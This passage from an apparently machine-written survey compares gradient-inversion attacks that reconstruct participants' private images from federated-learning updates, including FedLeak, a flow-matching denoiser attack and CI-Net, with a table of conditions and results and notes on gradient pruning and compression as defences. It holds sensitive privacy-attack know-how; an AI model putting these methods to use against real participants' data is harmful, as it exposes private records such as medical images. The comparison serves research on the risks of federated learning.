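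The result doesn't show that Swin-T or ViT-B/16 would leak to CI-Net, because Ren and Zhang gave their ResNet-18 sigmoid units, which they acknowledge make it easier to attack. When the participant discarded 90% of the gradient entries, CI-Net's score fell from 0.653 to 0.109 on the larger ImageNet images, but only from 0.987 to 0.851 on CIFAR-10. Discarding them lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 percentage points.

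Conflicting results on vision transformers are another reason for caution. Valadi and colleagues found ViT-B/16 the hardest network to invert, but they note that GradViT reconstructed 224 × 224 images from vision transformers and that its developers found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks. GradViT uses batch normalisation statistics from a separate, pretrained convolutional network to make its images look natural, and Valadi and colleagues exclude such learned priors from their conclusions.

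### Success under realistic conditions

Du and colleagues tested 13 models on eight datasets and, like Valadi and colleagues, reached a sceptical conclusion. Matching attacks worked only early in training. They performed worse as batches grew from 1 to 100 images and resolution rose from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512, and even good reconstructions could lose the details that carry the private information. Compressing the gradient was enough to stop the attacks.

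Fan and colleagues disagree, reporting high-fidelity reconstructions with their attack, FedLeak. It matches only a selected subset of the gradient entries and adds a penalty on the gradients of the dummy data. They identified eight factors that affect how well attacks work, and set them to values common in federated-learning studies and industrial software, particularly in healthcare. In their tests, the server knows the learning rate and batch size but has no batch statistics and no data resembling the participant's.

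How well these results carry over depends on how participants train. When Xia and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 local steps, FedLeak did slightly worse than the plain cosine attack.

Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, address the problem of several local steps by computing the gradient at a point between the first and last weights, as the surrogate method does. Their prior is a flow-matching model, which learns to turn noise into images along straight lines. During training, the model sees blends of a noise image $x_0$ and a real image $x_1$,

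$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and learns to predict the direction from one to the other, $x_1 - x_0$. The attack feeds the candidate image to this model and penalises the squared length of the predicted direction, while $t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the course of the search. The idea is that a realistic image needs little correction.

This is only approximately true. At $t = 1$ the blend is the real image with no noise, so a perfectly trained model predicts the image minus the average noise, which is zero. The prediction is therefore the image itself, and the penalty favours low contrast instead of realism. Baglin and colleagues found that the penalty still shrank as they removed noise from an image, so it can work as a denoiser. Their test doesn't show whether the penalty distinguishes the private photograph from another realistic one, so faithful details still have to come from the gradient.

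Baglin and colleagues report that their attack beats earlier ones on pixel, perceptual and feature-based measures. They also report that it keeps working later in training, with larger batches, and when participants add noise to their gradients, clip them or discard some entries. The flow model learned from an unrelated dataset, so the attack avoids a common objection to generator-based attacks, that the attacker needs images like the private ones.

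The other recent successful attack, by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, exactly recovers most images in large batches, but from a two-layer network. The table compares the conditions for each attack. The server follows the protocol in every case.

| Evaluation | Network | Data behind the update | What the attacker has besides the model and update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Standard ImageNet classifiers | One image, one step | Label, statistics from other images | Partial success on Swin-T only |
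| Du and colleagues | 13 models | 1 to 100 images | Varies by attack | Works only early in training |
| Fan and colleagues | Settings drawn from federated-learning practice | Settings drawn from practice | Learning rate, batch size, inferred labels | High-fidelity images |
| Baglin and colleagues | Several models, at different stages of training | Several images, many steps | Number of images, flow model trained on unrelated data | Better than earlier attacks |
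| Ren and Zhang, using CI-Net | ResNet-18 with sigmoid units | 16 images, one step | Untrained generator | SSIM of 0.65 on ImageNet |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Two fully connected layers, random weights | Up to 128 images, one step | Nothing | About 95% of ImageNet images recovered at 128 |

The last two rows involve networks that few people would use to classify photographs. FedLeak and the flow-matching attack are a more serious challenge to the sceptics, since both target ordinary federated learning and neither needs private batch statistics. Running both attacks and CI-Net on the ImageNet networks whose gradients Valadi and colleagues could not invert would test the disagreement directly.

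Small medical networks may be the most exposed. Valadi and colleagues warn that their negative results don't cover common medical-imaging set-ups, which often combine small convolutional networks, low resolution and pre-activation designs. The configurations they found vulnerable share these features. In Ren and Zhang's tests, three of the four attacks above scored much higher on chest X-rays than on ImageNet photographs. Some of that gap may arise because chest X-rays look alike, which would raise the SSIM of even a generic reconstruction.
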